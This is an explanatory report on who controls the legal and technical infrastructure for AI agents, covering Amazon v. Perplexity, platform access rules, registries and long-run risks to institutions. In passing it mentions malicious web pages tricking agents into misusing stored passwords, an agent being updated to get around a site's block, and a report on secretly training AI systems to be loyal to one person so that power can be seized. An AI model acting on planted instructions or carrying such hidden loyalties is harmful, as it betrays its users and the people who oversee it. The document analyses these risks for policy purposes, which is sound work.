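Communication is the most open layer. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol and Google created the Agent2Agent Protocol, but both now belong to projects at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software. Companies that build agents still have a lot of influence there. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the project that the Model Context Protocol now belongs to, but none of them can close the protocol to competitors.

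Agent identity is more fragmented. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, helps a company manage the agents it uses. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists it among several tools that are getting better at identifying agents.

Governments know least about the models. Hadfield, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, proposed in 2023 that developers register their most advanced models and confidentially tell the government about the training data, computing power, safety tests and known risks. The models would not have to pass any particular test. Buyers would have to check that a model was registered, as in Hadfield's plan for agents, so a government could halt a dangerous model without owning any part of the model layer.

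A government agency can have full legal authority over a decision but little control over the software that makes it. In 2024, the consultancy Deloitte had contracts for the Medicaid eligibility systems in about half of US states. A state that finds a mistake in such a system may have to pay its contractor to correct it.

### How owners make rules, and why the rules last

Owners can make rules through contracts. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes terms of service as private regulation, with clauses such as "no bots" and "no credential sharing". A site can enforce such a clause in court, but blocking or slowing the agent is usually quicker, and the site doesn't have to tell the user.

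Default settings also work as rules, because most people never change them. Cloudflare's default for new websites, described earlier, can block a tenant's agent from a page of flat listings. In May 2026 Amazon made its own AI shopping assistant the default in its search bar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). A platform could charge outside agents a fee for each purchase, which would make its own agent look cheaper.

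Competition between registries may not correct a bad rule. Suppose 900 of a city's 1,000 landlords accept only agents on registry A, which costs 20 a year, and the other 100 accept only agents on registry B, which costs 5. Most tenants will pay for A because it reaches nine times as many landlords, and landlords will stay with A because most tenants use it. This network effect lets A raise its price or tighten its rules without losing many users.

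The problem is worse because an agent that leaves A may lose its record of completed leases and look like a newcomer on B. A law could weaken both effects by requiring registries to recognise each other's identifiers and let users take their records with them. Chaffer and colleagues note that unclear liability also helps big companies, because they can better manage legal uncertainty.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

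The main legal dispute about agents' access to websites is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. On 19 August 2025 Amazon set up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

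Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that in March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. On this reasoning, an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order before it took effect.

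On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the technical facts behind the ruling. Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

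The court held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot be the party that accesses Amazon. Since Perplexity only received screenshots and sent instructions, the user was the one who accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

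The court found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. Rijo therefore goes too far in telling retailers, in the article's summary, that no statute lets them bar agents. The ruling covers two statutes and one product's design. McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges expressly left other claims open.

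The result may also depend on where an agent runs. If the tenant's agent uses a browser on the tenant's laptop, the tenant is probably the one accessing the listings site. If it runs on its supplier's servers and logs in from there, a court might decide that the supplier is. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the ruling to encourage developers to build agents that work through users' own browsers and devices. An agent's location is a poor basis for deciding what it may do, since most tenants won't know where theirs runs.

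### From hacking law to contract law

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The accusation matters because the ruling depended on how those servers work. The case is unresolved as of early December 2026, with no recorded decision on the amended complaint.

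The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, so Amazon's most obvious target is its own customers, whose accounts it could close. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would need a further argument, such as that Perplexity had induced customers to break the terms. Commenting on McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman warns that if sites rely on contracts to keep agents out, ordinary people could face legal claims because they didn't check the terms of every site they visited.

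Amazon has also continued to block agents itself. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, and telling Muse's users that an unauthorised agent violates the conditions they had accepted. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). The August ruling limited one way of suing over access but gave agents no right to enter, so the tenant's practical position is worse than the ruling suggests.

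### The platforms' case

Platforms have good reasons to want some control. An agent that holds a customer's password is a security risk, because a thief might steal the password or a malicious web page might trick the agent into misusing it. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse keeps the credentials in secure storage and cannot see them.

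Agents can also put a heavy load on a site. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query can generate 20 times the traffic of a human user. Agents make fraud harder to detect too, because many sites check for unusual clicking and scrolling, and a customer's agent may click and scroll like a thief's program. If an agent orders the wrong pushchair, the customer will probably ask the shop for a refund, although the shop chose neither the agent nor the instruction.

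Amazon argues that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. The comparison is fair on openness but weaker on the right to refuse, because a delivery app sells a service to the public using the restaurant's name, while a personal agent does something its user could do alone.

Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents out. Its own "Buy for Me" agent completes purchases from other retailers inside Amazon's app, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. Perplexity told Insurance Journal (2025) that Amazon cared more about showing people ads than about making shopping easier. Amazon's security concerns may still be valid, but its commercial interest is a reason for others to assess them too.

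### Delegation, transparency and proportional restriction

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles for deciding when a site may turn an agent away:

- Delegation. People who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent they have authorised. The agent must stay within its instructions, so it may not also collect training data for its developer.
- Transparency. Platforms should disclose which agents they restrict and why. Agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. Where a person could visit a site anonymously, the agent need only show that somebody has authorised it.
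- Proportional restriction. A restriction must address a concrete risk and must work. No milder measure should be enough, and the costs should not outweigh the benefits.

In the Amazon dispute, these principles would allow Amazon to block an agent that hides its identity, because that breaks the transparency principle. But if the agent identified itself, stored no passwords and stayed within a traffic limit, a complete ban would be hard to justify. A site could still ban agents to protect a space meant for people, such as a support group.

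One of Pattison and colleagues' arguments for the delegation principle is weak. They argue that a platform may stop a customer from sharing an account with a friend because the friend gets something for nothing, but that an AI agent gains no private benefit. Even if the agent itself gains nothing, the company that supplies it earns subscription or advertising revenue and may take over the relationship with the customer.

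Pattison and colleagues suggest that protecting advertising revenue may not justify blocking agents, because people may already use ad blockers. This is debatable, since a news site that can afford to lose some advertising revenue might not survive if agents made most of the visits. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to make small payments for content instead, and would allow restrictions based on cost while such markets develop.

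US law does not impose these principles. The Supreme Court held in *Trinko* (2004) that companies generally have no duty to help their rivals. Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission could act against platforms that secretly degrade agents' access, because this may deceive paying customers. They see disclosure as the most realistic subject for new legislation. Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft on agents' access to platforms in June 2026.

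### Banks and outside software

Banks were already having similar disputes over budgeting and payment apps before AI agents existed. In 2019 a security change at PNC, a large US bank, stopped many customers from connecting their accounts to the payment app Venmo. PNC suggested they use Zelle, a payment service it partly owned. In 2025 JPMorgan Chase pressed the companies that connect such apps to accounts to pay for customers' data, and one of the largest, Plaid, agreed. An AI agent that logs in with its user's password faces the same obstacles, as well as the common rule against sharing passwords.

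The European Union chose a different approach in its second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018. A licensed payment company can start a payment from a customer's account if the customer consents. It does not need a contract with the bank, but it must identify itself to the bank. The bank may refuse access only for justified reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent use, and must report any refusal to a regulator. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer and can then recover the money from the payment company if that company was at fault.

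These rules closely resemble the three principles, so a legislature can put such principles into practice. They also specify who pays for mistakes, which Pattison and colleagues leave mostly open. But they depend on licensing, which is expensive, and would not cover a program that a tenant runs at home.

### MERS and Direct File

Private companies can also gain control of legal infrastructure with little public debate. US counties keep public records of mortgages and traditionally charged a fee to record each change of lender. In the 1990s, large lenders and the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set up Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems (MERS) to avoid recording each change with the county. The county recorded MERS as the lender's representative. Members could then sell the loan to each other many times and record each sale only in the MERS database.

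MERS made selling loans faster and cheaper, and by the 2008 financial crisis it covered roughly 60% of US mortgages. When lenders began seizing homes, many borrowers could not tell from public records who owned their debt. Courts disagreed about what MERS could lawfully do. Minnesota's highest court largely accepted the system in 2009, but Washington's held in 2012 that MERS could not act as the lender under state law unless it held the loan document. In 2011 federal regulators ordered MERS to better supervise the people who signed documents in its name, many of whom worked for its members. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, completed its purchase of the company behind MERS in 2018.

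Hadfield objects that private registries for agents can manage relations between their members, but not with outsiders. This fits the history of MERS. The lenders had agreed to its rules, but the counties that lost fees and the borrowers who lost homes had no vote on them.

US tax filing is an example of private control over software that applies public law. In 2002 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) promised not to offer its own filing software, and in return a group of companies agreed to offer most taxpayers free versions of theirs. Few people used them. In 2019 journalists found that Intuit, which makes TurboTax, had hidden its free version from search engines, and the IRS dropped its promise. Intuit later paid $141 million to settle states' claims that it had steered people who qualified for free filing into paid products.

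The IRS launched its own free tax-filing service, Direct File, in 2024. Nearly 300,000 people in 25 states used it in 2025, but the Trump administration ended it before the 2026 filing season, citing low use and high cost. The service had only a limited trial, running for two seasons in at most half the states. Public ownership does not guarantee that a service will last, since a new government can close it. However, the IRS had published much of the code in 2025, so a state or charity can reuse its encoding of the tax rules.

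### The case for private rules

Private rules can work where governments are weak or slow. At medieval fairs, merchants from different cities took disputes to judges who were often merchants themselves and had no police to enforce their rulings. In 1990 the economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled how this could work. In their model, a trader asked the judge before a deal whether the other side had failed to pay an earlier judgment. Anyone who had not paid lost future business, so paying was usually worthwhile. An AI agent could make the same check against a registry in milliseconds.

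History supports private courts less than the model suggests. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie found that public authorities ran courts and enforced contracts at the fairs of Champagne, one of the best-known examples. The threat of lost business also works best among people who trade often, and does little to protect a tenant who rents a flat once every few years.

Speed is a better argument for private provision. The Model Context Protocol was first published in November 2024 and had gone through several revisions by July 2026. The UN's model law on automated contracting is four months older than the protocol, and countries have been slow to enact it.

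### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want to combine private expertise with public control. In their "regulatory market", the government sets the results it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Each company that builds or uses AI must choose one of these regulators and follow its requirements. A regulator that fails to deliver the results loses its licence.

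For the housing grant, the government might require that agencies' AI agents wrongly refuse no more than 1% of eligible tenants. One private regulator might have officials decide a sample of claims again, while another might test the agents with invented claims. Each agency would choose a regulator, partly on price. The government would check how many tenants each regulator's clients wrongly refused, without needing to know which test was best.

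The nearest existing model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that makes rules for US securities brokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and must approve its rules. But FINRA has no competitor, and Hadfield notes that some critics think it has become too much like a government agency. Hadfield wants several competing regulators, so that they have a reason to invent better tests and the government can close one without leaving an industry unsupervised.

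Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that leniency stops being profitable once a regulator loses its licence, and that private regulators with their own income may be harder to mislead than underfunded public ones. Her argument is plausible when failures are frequent and easy to count, as wrongful refusals could be.

It is much less convincing for rare disasters. Suppose the target is a 1% yearly chance that a company's agents cause a serious data leak, and two regulators have 20 client companies each. The careful regulator meets the target, but the lax one lets its clients' risk rise to 3%. If leaks are independent, the chance of a year without one is 82% for the careful regulator and 54% for the lax one. Over ten years, the careful regulator's clients would average two leaks in total and the lax regulator's clients six. The government could eventually tell which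 regulator was lax, but only after the harm had happened.

Critics of private control also argue that companies that build agents should not run the system that judges them. Hadfield would require private regulators to be independent of the companies they supervise. She expects regulators to use AI to test AI, so that rule would need to cover technology as well as ownership. For example, a regulator that tested OpenAI's agents with an OpenAI model would depend on the company it supervised.

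### Choosing an owner for each layer

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | Can cover everyone and make its records count in court | May be slow to change, and the state could misuse the records |
| Open standard under a neutral foundation | Anyone can use it, and no company can close it | Cannot force anyone to join, and big sponsors have the most influence |
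| Licensed private providers | Competition can improve tests and services | Works only if the government can measure results and withdraw licences |

The record of who is responsible for an agent should be public, because it mainly helps people who never agreed to a private registry's rules. Message and credential formats suit an open standard, since engineers need to revise them often and a bad version mostly causes inconvenience. Licensed companies could test agents and help people register them, but the government should set the targets and check rare, severe risks itself.

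These options can work together. Internet domain names already combine a central list with competition. One company, Verisign, keeps the list of names ending in ".com", while many registrars sell the names. Customers can move a name from one registrar to another. A public agent registry could similarly let private companies handle registrations, as long as tenants could switch companies without losing their agents' records.

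A legal rule would do more than a new owner to settle whether agents can access websites. A legislature could first require agents to identify themselves and large platforms to publish their reasons for blocking agents. It could then add a right of access to services that people cannot easily avoid, such as banks, while leaving small shops free to refuse agents.

A public body that hires a contractor to encode its rules should own the code, the test cases and the record of how officials interpreted each provision. A housing agency, for example, could then change contractors without having to work out again what "good reason" means in its rules. The public body should negotiate ownership before signing the contract, because a contractor that already runs the only working system has little reason to agree.

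## Long-run risks to institutions

When a housing agency cannot get its code back from a contractor, the problem affects one scheme. Several writers argue that many such losses over decades could weaken courts, regulators and elected governments as a whole. They variously blame missing infrastructure, private control, government AI agents that obey any order, and a shrinking need for people. In each case, some of the early steps have already happened, but the decline itself is a forecast.

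### Courts and regulators that fall behind

*Law at the Speed of AI* predicts "broad economic instability" if companies keep deploying agents faster than states can constrain them and unregistered agents can copy themselves. The reasoning behind such warnings has roughly four steps:

1. People and firms let agents handle a growing share of purchases, contracts and claims.
2. More and more victims cannot find out who is responsible, or cannot get a ruling in time for it to matter.
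3. They stop turning to courts and regulators.
4. Courts and regulators lose control of large parts of economic life.

The use of agents is growing fast from a low base, and some courts already blame AI-written claims for their rising workload. It is less clear that harm is becoming harder to trace. The attack on Hugging Face was traced to OpenAI, but one case is little evidence about unsolved attacks.

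Even a modest gap between growth in disputes and growth in court capacity adds up over time. If disputes grew by 20% a year and capacity by 2%, courts that can hear every case today could hear only about a fifth of cases in ten years. But capacity might grow faster than 2% if courts use AI to speed up their own work.

Financial markets have already faced this problem. Hadfield and Koh cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, too quickly for any regulator to intervene. But prices recovered most of the loss the same day, and US regulators then introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares.

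The claim that slow courts would lead to general instability is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes businesses would keep dealing with agents they cannot identify, even after losing money to them, which banks and landlords have good reason not to do. Card companies also settle huge numbers of disputed purchases without a judge and without stopping trade. If courts fell behind, more disputes would probably move to private systems like these, so the more likely danger is that companies end up making the rules.

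### Private rules that a government can no longer replace

A government can tolerate relying on a contractor's version of its rules as long as it could write a replacement. According to the lock-in argument, it gradually loses that ability. The contractor's reading of a statute becomes the one applied in practice, the officials who understood the subject retire, and the company keeps the records of how the rules work. When the contract ends, the government has little choice but to renew it.

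*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a US federal government that is cutting its expert workforce while its agencies report 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Lock-in could begin this way, but this doesn't show that it has, because an agency might use a commercial model to summarise letters and still employ people who know the rules.

The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, warns that the gap in capacity between the public and private sectors could widen further. It points out that state capacity declined during the internet era, though it says how much technology caused this is debatable. It also criticises governments for responding to AI mainly with mandates and constraints. This criticism complicates the case for more safeguards, because every audit and review takes up the time of officials who might otherwise be learning to build the systems themselves.

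Georgetown Law (2026) describes agencies as both too constrained and under-equipped, and traces many of their failings to a time before the internet. Comparing agencies with a well-run, self-sufficient civil service would therefore exaggerate what they have lost to AI suppliers.

Governments never had knowledge of the models themselves. As Hadfield and Koh explain, a regulator can test a car or a medicine without knowing everything that happens inside the company. The most advanced AI models, however, cost too much for government or university laboratories to reproduce, and their developers keep the training data and methods secret. Regulators can usually demand confidential information once they know what they want to regulate, but governments do not yet know what they want to regulate in AI and need the information to find out.

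Dependence on a few models could also weaken the checks between branches of government. *Superintelligence and Law* describes a scenario in which one agent drafts legislation and another writes judicial opinions, both built on the same company's model. A court is supposed to notice when a statute is badly written or unfair, but a model may miss flaws that come from tendencies it shares with the model that drafted the statute. ChatGPT has already written a local law on water meters, which a Brazilian city passed in 2023.

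Lock-in would last decades only if governments could neither hire the skills back nor switch suppliers, which seems less certain than the warnings suggest. The US tax agency built Direct File after years of relying on companies, although the service did not last. Agents that write software should also make it cheaper to replace an old system, provided the government owns the test cases that show whether the new one works.

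### The loss of officials who can refuse

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor" where the state is strong enough to govern and society is strong enough to restrain it. They warn that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could push countries out of the corridor in either direction. The state could become an "absent Leviathan" that loses its legitimacy to private actors with powerful AI, much as predicted in the arguments about weak courts and lock-in, or a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI to watch and control its people.

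Despotic governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people have refused. In August 1991, during an attempted coup in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that this protection would disappear if governments replaced their staff with obedient AI henchmen. They argue that such a government would be much more prone to abuse and tyranny.

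*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly deploy AI systems loyal only to one person, or someone could secretly train such loyalty into systems that a government believes it controls. A few people could also keep the most capable systems for themselves.

Suppose a minister wants to cut off housing grants to opposition supporters, and the order needs the cooperation of 20 officials. If each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, there is an 88% chance that at least one refuses. If 20 copies of one model replace them, all the copies decide the same way, and the model has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance of any refusal is only 10%. A single refusal may not stop the order, but it could delay it or bring it to a journalist's attention.

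The calculation changes if the agents follow the law. A model that refuses 99% of unlawful orders is a better barrier than those 20 officials, and human refusal is far from reliable, as Robodebt showed. However, a minister who controls the model can retrain it and change every copy at once, instead of having to find a willing replacement for each reluctant official. The protection therefore depends on who may alter the model and whether anyone outside the government would notice a change.

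By April 2026, agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the 3,611 federal uses of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Neither figure shows how many officials with the power to refuse an order have gone. The intention to replace staff is easier to document. In February 2025, an official watching the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, told the Washington Post that "the end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines". Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* concludes that DOGE's plans were more about consolidating power than benefiting the public, but adds that another administration could put the same technology to better use.

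Officials can also lose the ability to refuse while keeping their jobs. In February 2026 the US government created a category of career officials whom it can dismiss at will, without the usual procedures or appeals, which makes refusal riskier with or without AI. Habit may also make officials less able to refuse. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes research suggesting that people who do highly automated work gradually become worse at spotting errors and resisting conformity, especially when the drawbacks of questioning the system seem to outweigh the benefits.

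These risks are not inevitable. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) describe "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility gets lost between officials and machines. They argue that these result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution, not from AI itself. A legislature could, for example, require a named official to approve every arrest or seizure of property, and protect that official from dismissal for refusing.

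### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a decline in human influence as people stop being needed. Law-following agents would not prevent this decline, because in this account no agent has to break a law or seek power for it to happen.

People visibly influence institutions through voting and consumer choice. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people's labour and thinking may be a more important, though less visible, source of influence. States need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys without being forced. Partly for this reason, they have educated their populations and given them political rights. If AI did most of the work, a government could raise its revenue from AI companies and run its offices and police with agents, so neglecting its citizens would do the government much less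 harm.

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of what happens when governments depend less on their citizens. Governments funded by oil have less need to tax citizens, who in turn take less part in politics. These governments can also use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect revenue from AI to have a similar effect. The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, and the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Institutions that are already strong may survive when a government comes to depend less on taxpayers. But even oil states need human soldiers and clerks, so no existing country shows what happens when a government can do without them as well.

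Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have considerable political influence in most democracies because they vote. This suggests that the vote can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Their case is weaker evidence about a society that needs almost nobody's labour, since pensioners have working relatives and workers expect to retire one day.

The argument also assumes that AI will replace people in nearly all intellectual work, not just change their jobs. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, despite several waves of automation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They do, but a pause of a few years would only delay disempowerment. To prevent it, progress would have to stop for good or stop short of replacing most workers.

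Some remedies could make matters worse. If the state taxed AI companies and shared the money out, people would not starve, but they would depend on the state more than it depended on them. A government that could stop most voters' income would have the power over them that the invented housing agency has over only a few tenants. Countries that kept people in important jobs might also fall behind those that did not, so Kulveit and colleagues consider limits on AI's influence mostly a stopgap. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

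In the milder future described in *Superintelligence and Law*, elections continue and politicians still make the final decisions, but AI systems advise them on what to enact, draft the text and explain what existing law means. People could still lose the ability to know or follow the law, because rules might change faster than they could learn them or demand precautions that only a machine could take. A rule that adjusted to each case in real time would no longer be general or public, and people could not plan around it. AI models already have a small part in writing rules that apply to them. Anthropic lists several Claude models among the contributors to the document that guides Claude's behaviour. Its staff invited the models to contribute, so people shared this work without losing control of it.

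The more extreme version, in which people can no longer afford food or land and may die out, requires further steps. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which some machines multiply faster than they should and buyers cannot reliably tell them from useful ones. The fast-multiplying machines take over until the economy consists entirely of AI producing AI and people consume nothing. The model shows that markets alone need not prevent this outcome, but not that governments would let it happen.

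### Caputo and Broughel on open government

AI might instead make governments easier to control. Caputo, a professor of government and policy at Johns Hopkins University, argues that American government has faced a dilemma since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Complicated problems need expert agencies, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to understand what the experts do. Legal requirements for records and reasons have grown in response, and now nobody can follow all the paperwork either. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in the standard for fine-particle air pollution. It processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule, although the law requires only a "concise general statement".

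In Caputo's view, the Supreme Court has tried to make government more accountable by making it simpler. In June 2026, for instance, it ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. This makes it clearer who is responsible but sacrifices expertise. AI could let a judge or citizen question a huge record directly, so agencies could remain complex and still be open to inspection.

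Caputo proposes three accompanying legal changes. In the housing grant example, the agency would have to keep a file on its AI agent's purpose, test results and versions. If an update changed how the agent applied "good reason", the agency would have to follow the procedure for amending a rule. Courts would trust the agency's decisions only to the extent that it had audited the agent to a set standard.

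Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that agencies' main problem is poor incentives rather than a lack of information. An agency that has already made up its mind could use AI to write a more convincing justification. Its published reasons may differ from the ones it acted on, in which case a tool that explains the published reasons would not show why the agency acted.

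AI may also make the information that agencies receive from public comments less reliable. In a government survey of 52 US programme offices, almost all reported that comments had led to some real change in their rules. Writing a detailed comment on a proposed rule used to require time and lawyers' fees, which suggested that the sender had a stake in the rule and something useful to say about it. Now anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing. Even before generative AI, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake, according to New York's attorney general. Broughel warns that if officials respond by discounting all comments, people with real knowledge will stop writing them.

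In a note published with the reply, Caputo concedes that greater capability may not bring accountability and that legal reform is probably necessary. But Congress, courts and the public could use AI to examine agencies, which would give officials a reason to behave better.

Robodebt seems to support Broughel's view that public access to government records has to come first. The department kept the legal warnings it had received and its tribunal defeats from the public, and better software for reading records would not have helped people who could not get them. If the department had been required to publish these records, outside scrutiny of the kind Caputo describes might have exposed the scheme years earlier.

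### The case for waiting

Lawmakers have usually responded to new technologies after problems appeared. American railways had been running for more than half a century when Congress created a commission to regulate them. Courts and legislatures applied existing contract law to the internet, adding a few short statutes. One view based on these precedents is that governments should let agents cause some trouble, find out which problems are real, and then write rules for those.

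The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* traces the debate about AI's future to the science fiction of the 1990s, and calls it a scandal that the dream of a sudden leap to superhuman AI still shapes that debate. This is a better objection to stories of an overnight takeover than to gradual disempowerment, which involves no such leap.

The history of the company gives more qualified support to waiting. Britain did not offer company owners general limited liability until 1855, but it had set up a general register in 1844, so companies were already identifiable while Parliament considered the hard question of liability. People also ran the courts and ministries while the law adapted to railways and companies, whereas AI agents may do some of the work of adapting the law to agents.

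Building too early is also risky, because a registry designed for the agents of 2026, each with one owner and one task, might work poorly if agents later merge and divide. But waiting can also entrench a bad standard. British railway engineers disagreed about how far apart the rails should be, and in trials in 1845 trains on the broad gauge were faster. Parliament chose the narrower gauge the next year, largely because companies had already laid far more of it. A legislature can reduce both risks by specifying the result it wants, such as that a victim can find a responsible person, and leaving the technical format open to revision.

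A more serious objection is that governments can use a universal registry for repression. Hadfield and Koh note that the surnames the Qin state imposed helped it organise forced labour and conscription as well as taxes. In ancient Athens, registration as a citizen determined who could own land and enforce contracts in court. If nobody may deal with an unregistered agent, a government could cut its critics off from banks and landlords by cancelling their agents' registrations. A registry meant to make up for weak courts would then strengthen a despotic state. At a minimum, cancelling a registration should require a court order.

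### What governments could measure now

Waiting is much safer if somebody is watching for signs of trouble. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the complexity of legislation. For institutions that handle legal tasks, some narrower measures would be easier to collect:

| Risk | Measure | Worrying trend |
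|---|---|---|
| Courts fall behind | Share of complaints about agents in which the victim can name a defendant within 30 days | Falls for several years |
| Private lock-in | Share of automated public schemes that the agency could rebuild from code and tests it owns | Falls as contracts come up for renewal |
| Loss of refusal | Number of people who must agree before the state detains someone or stops their income | Falls towards one or none |
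| Gradual disempowerment | Share of tax revenue that comes from people's work and spending | Falls while voters' influence on policy also weakens |

None of these trends would prove an argument right by itself. Tax revenue from work could fall because the population is ageing, for example, and victims might find it harder to name a defendant because more of them are complaining about small losses. Governments would also have to start collecting figures soon, so that later ones can be compared with them. The US inventory of AI uses could provide some of these figures over time if it recorded which systems can issue a decision without a person's agreement.

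Officials' skill is hard to count, but an agency can test it. A housing agency, for example, could switch off its AI agent for one day a year and have officials decide new claims from the statute and the tenants' letters. If they complete fewer claims on that day from one year to the next, or can no longer explain what counts as a good reason, the agency is losing the ability to replace its supplier.
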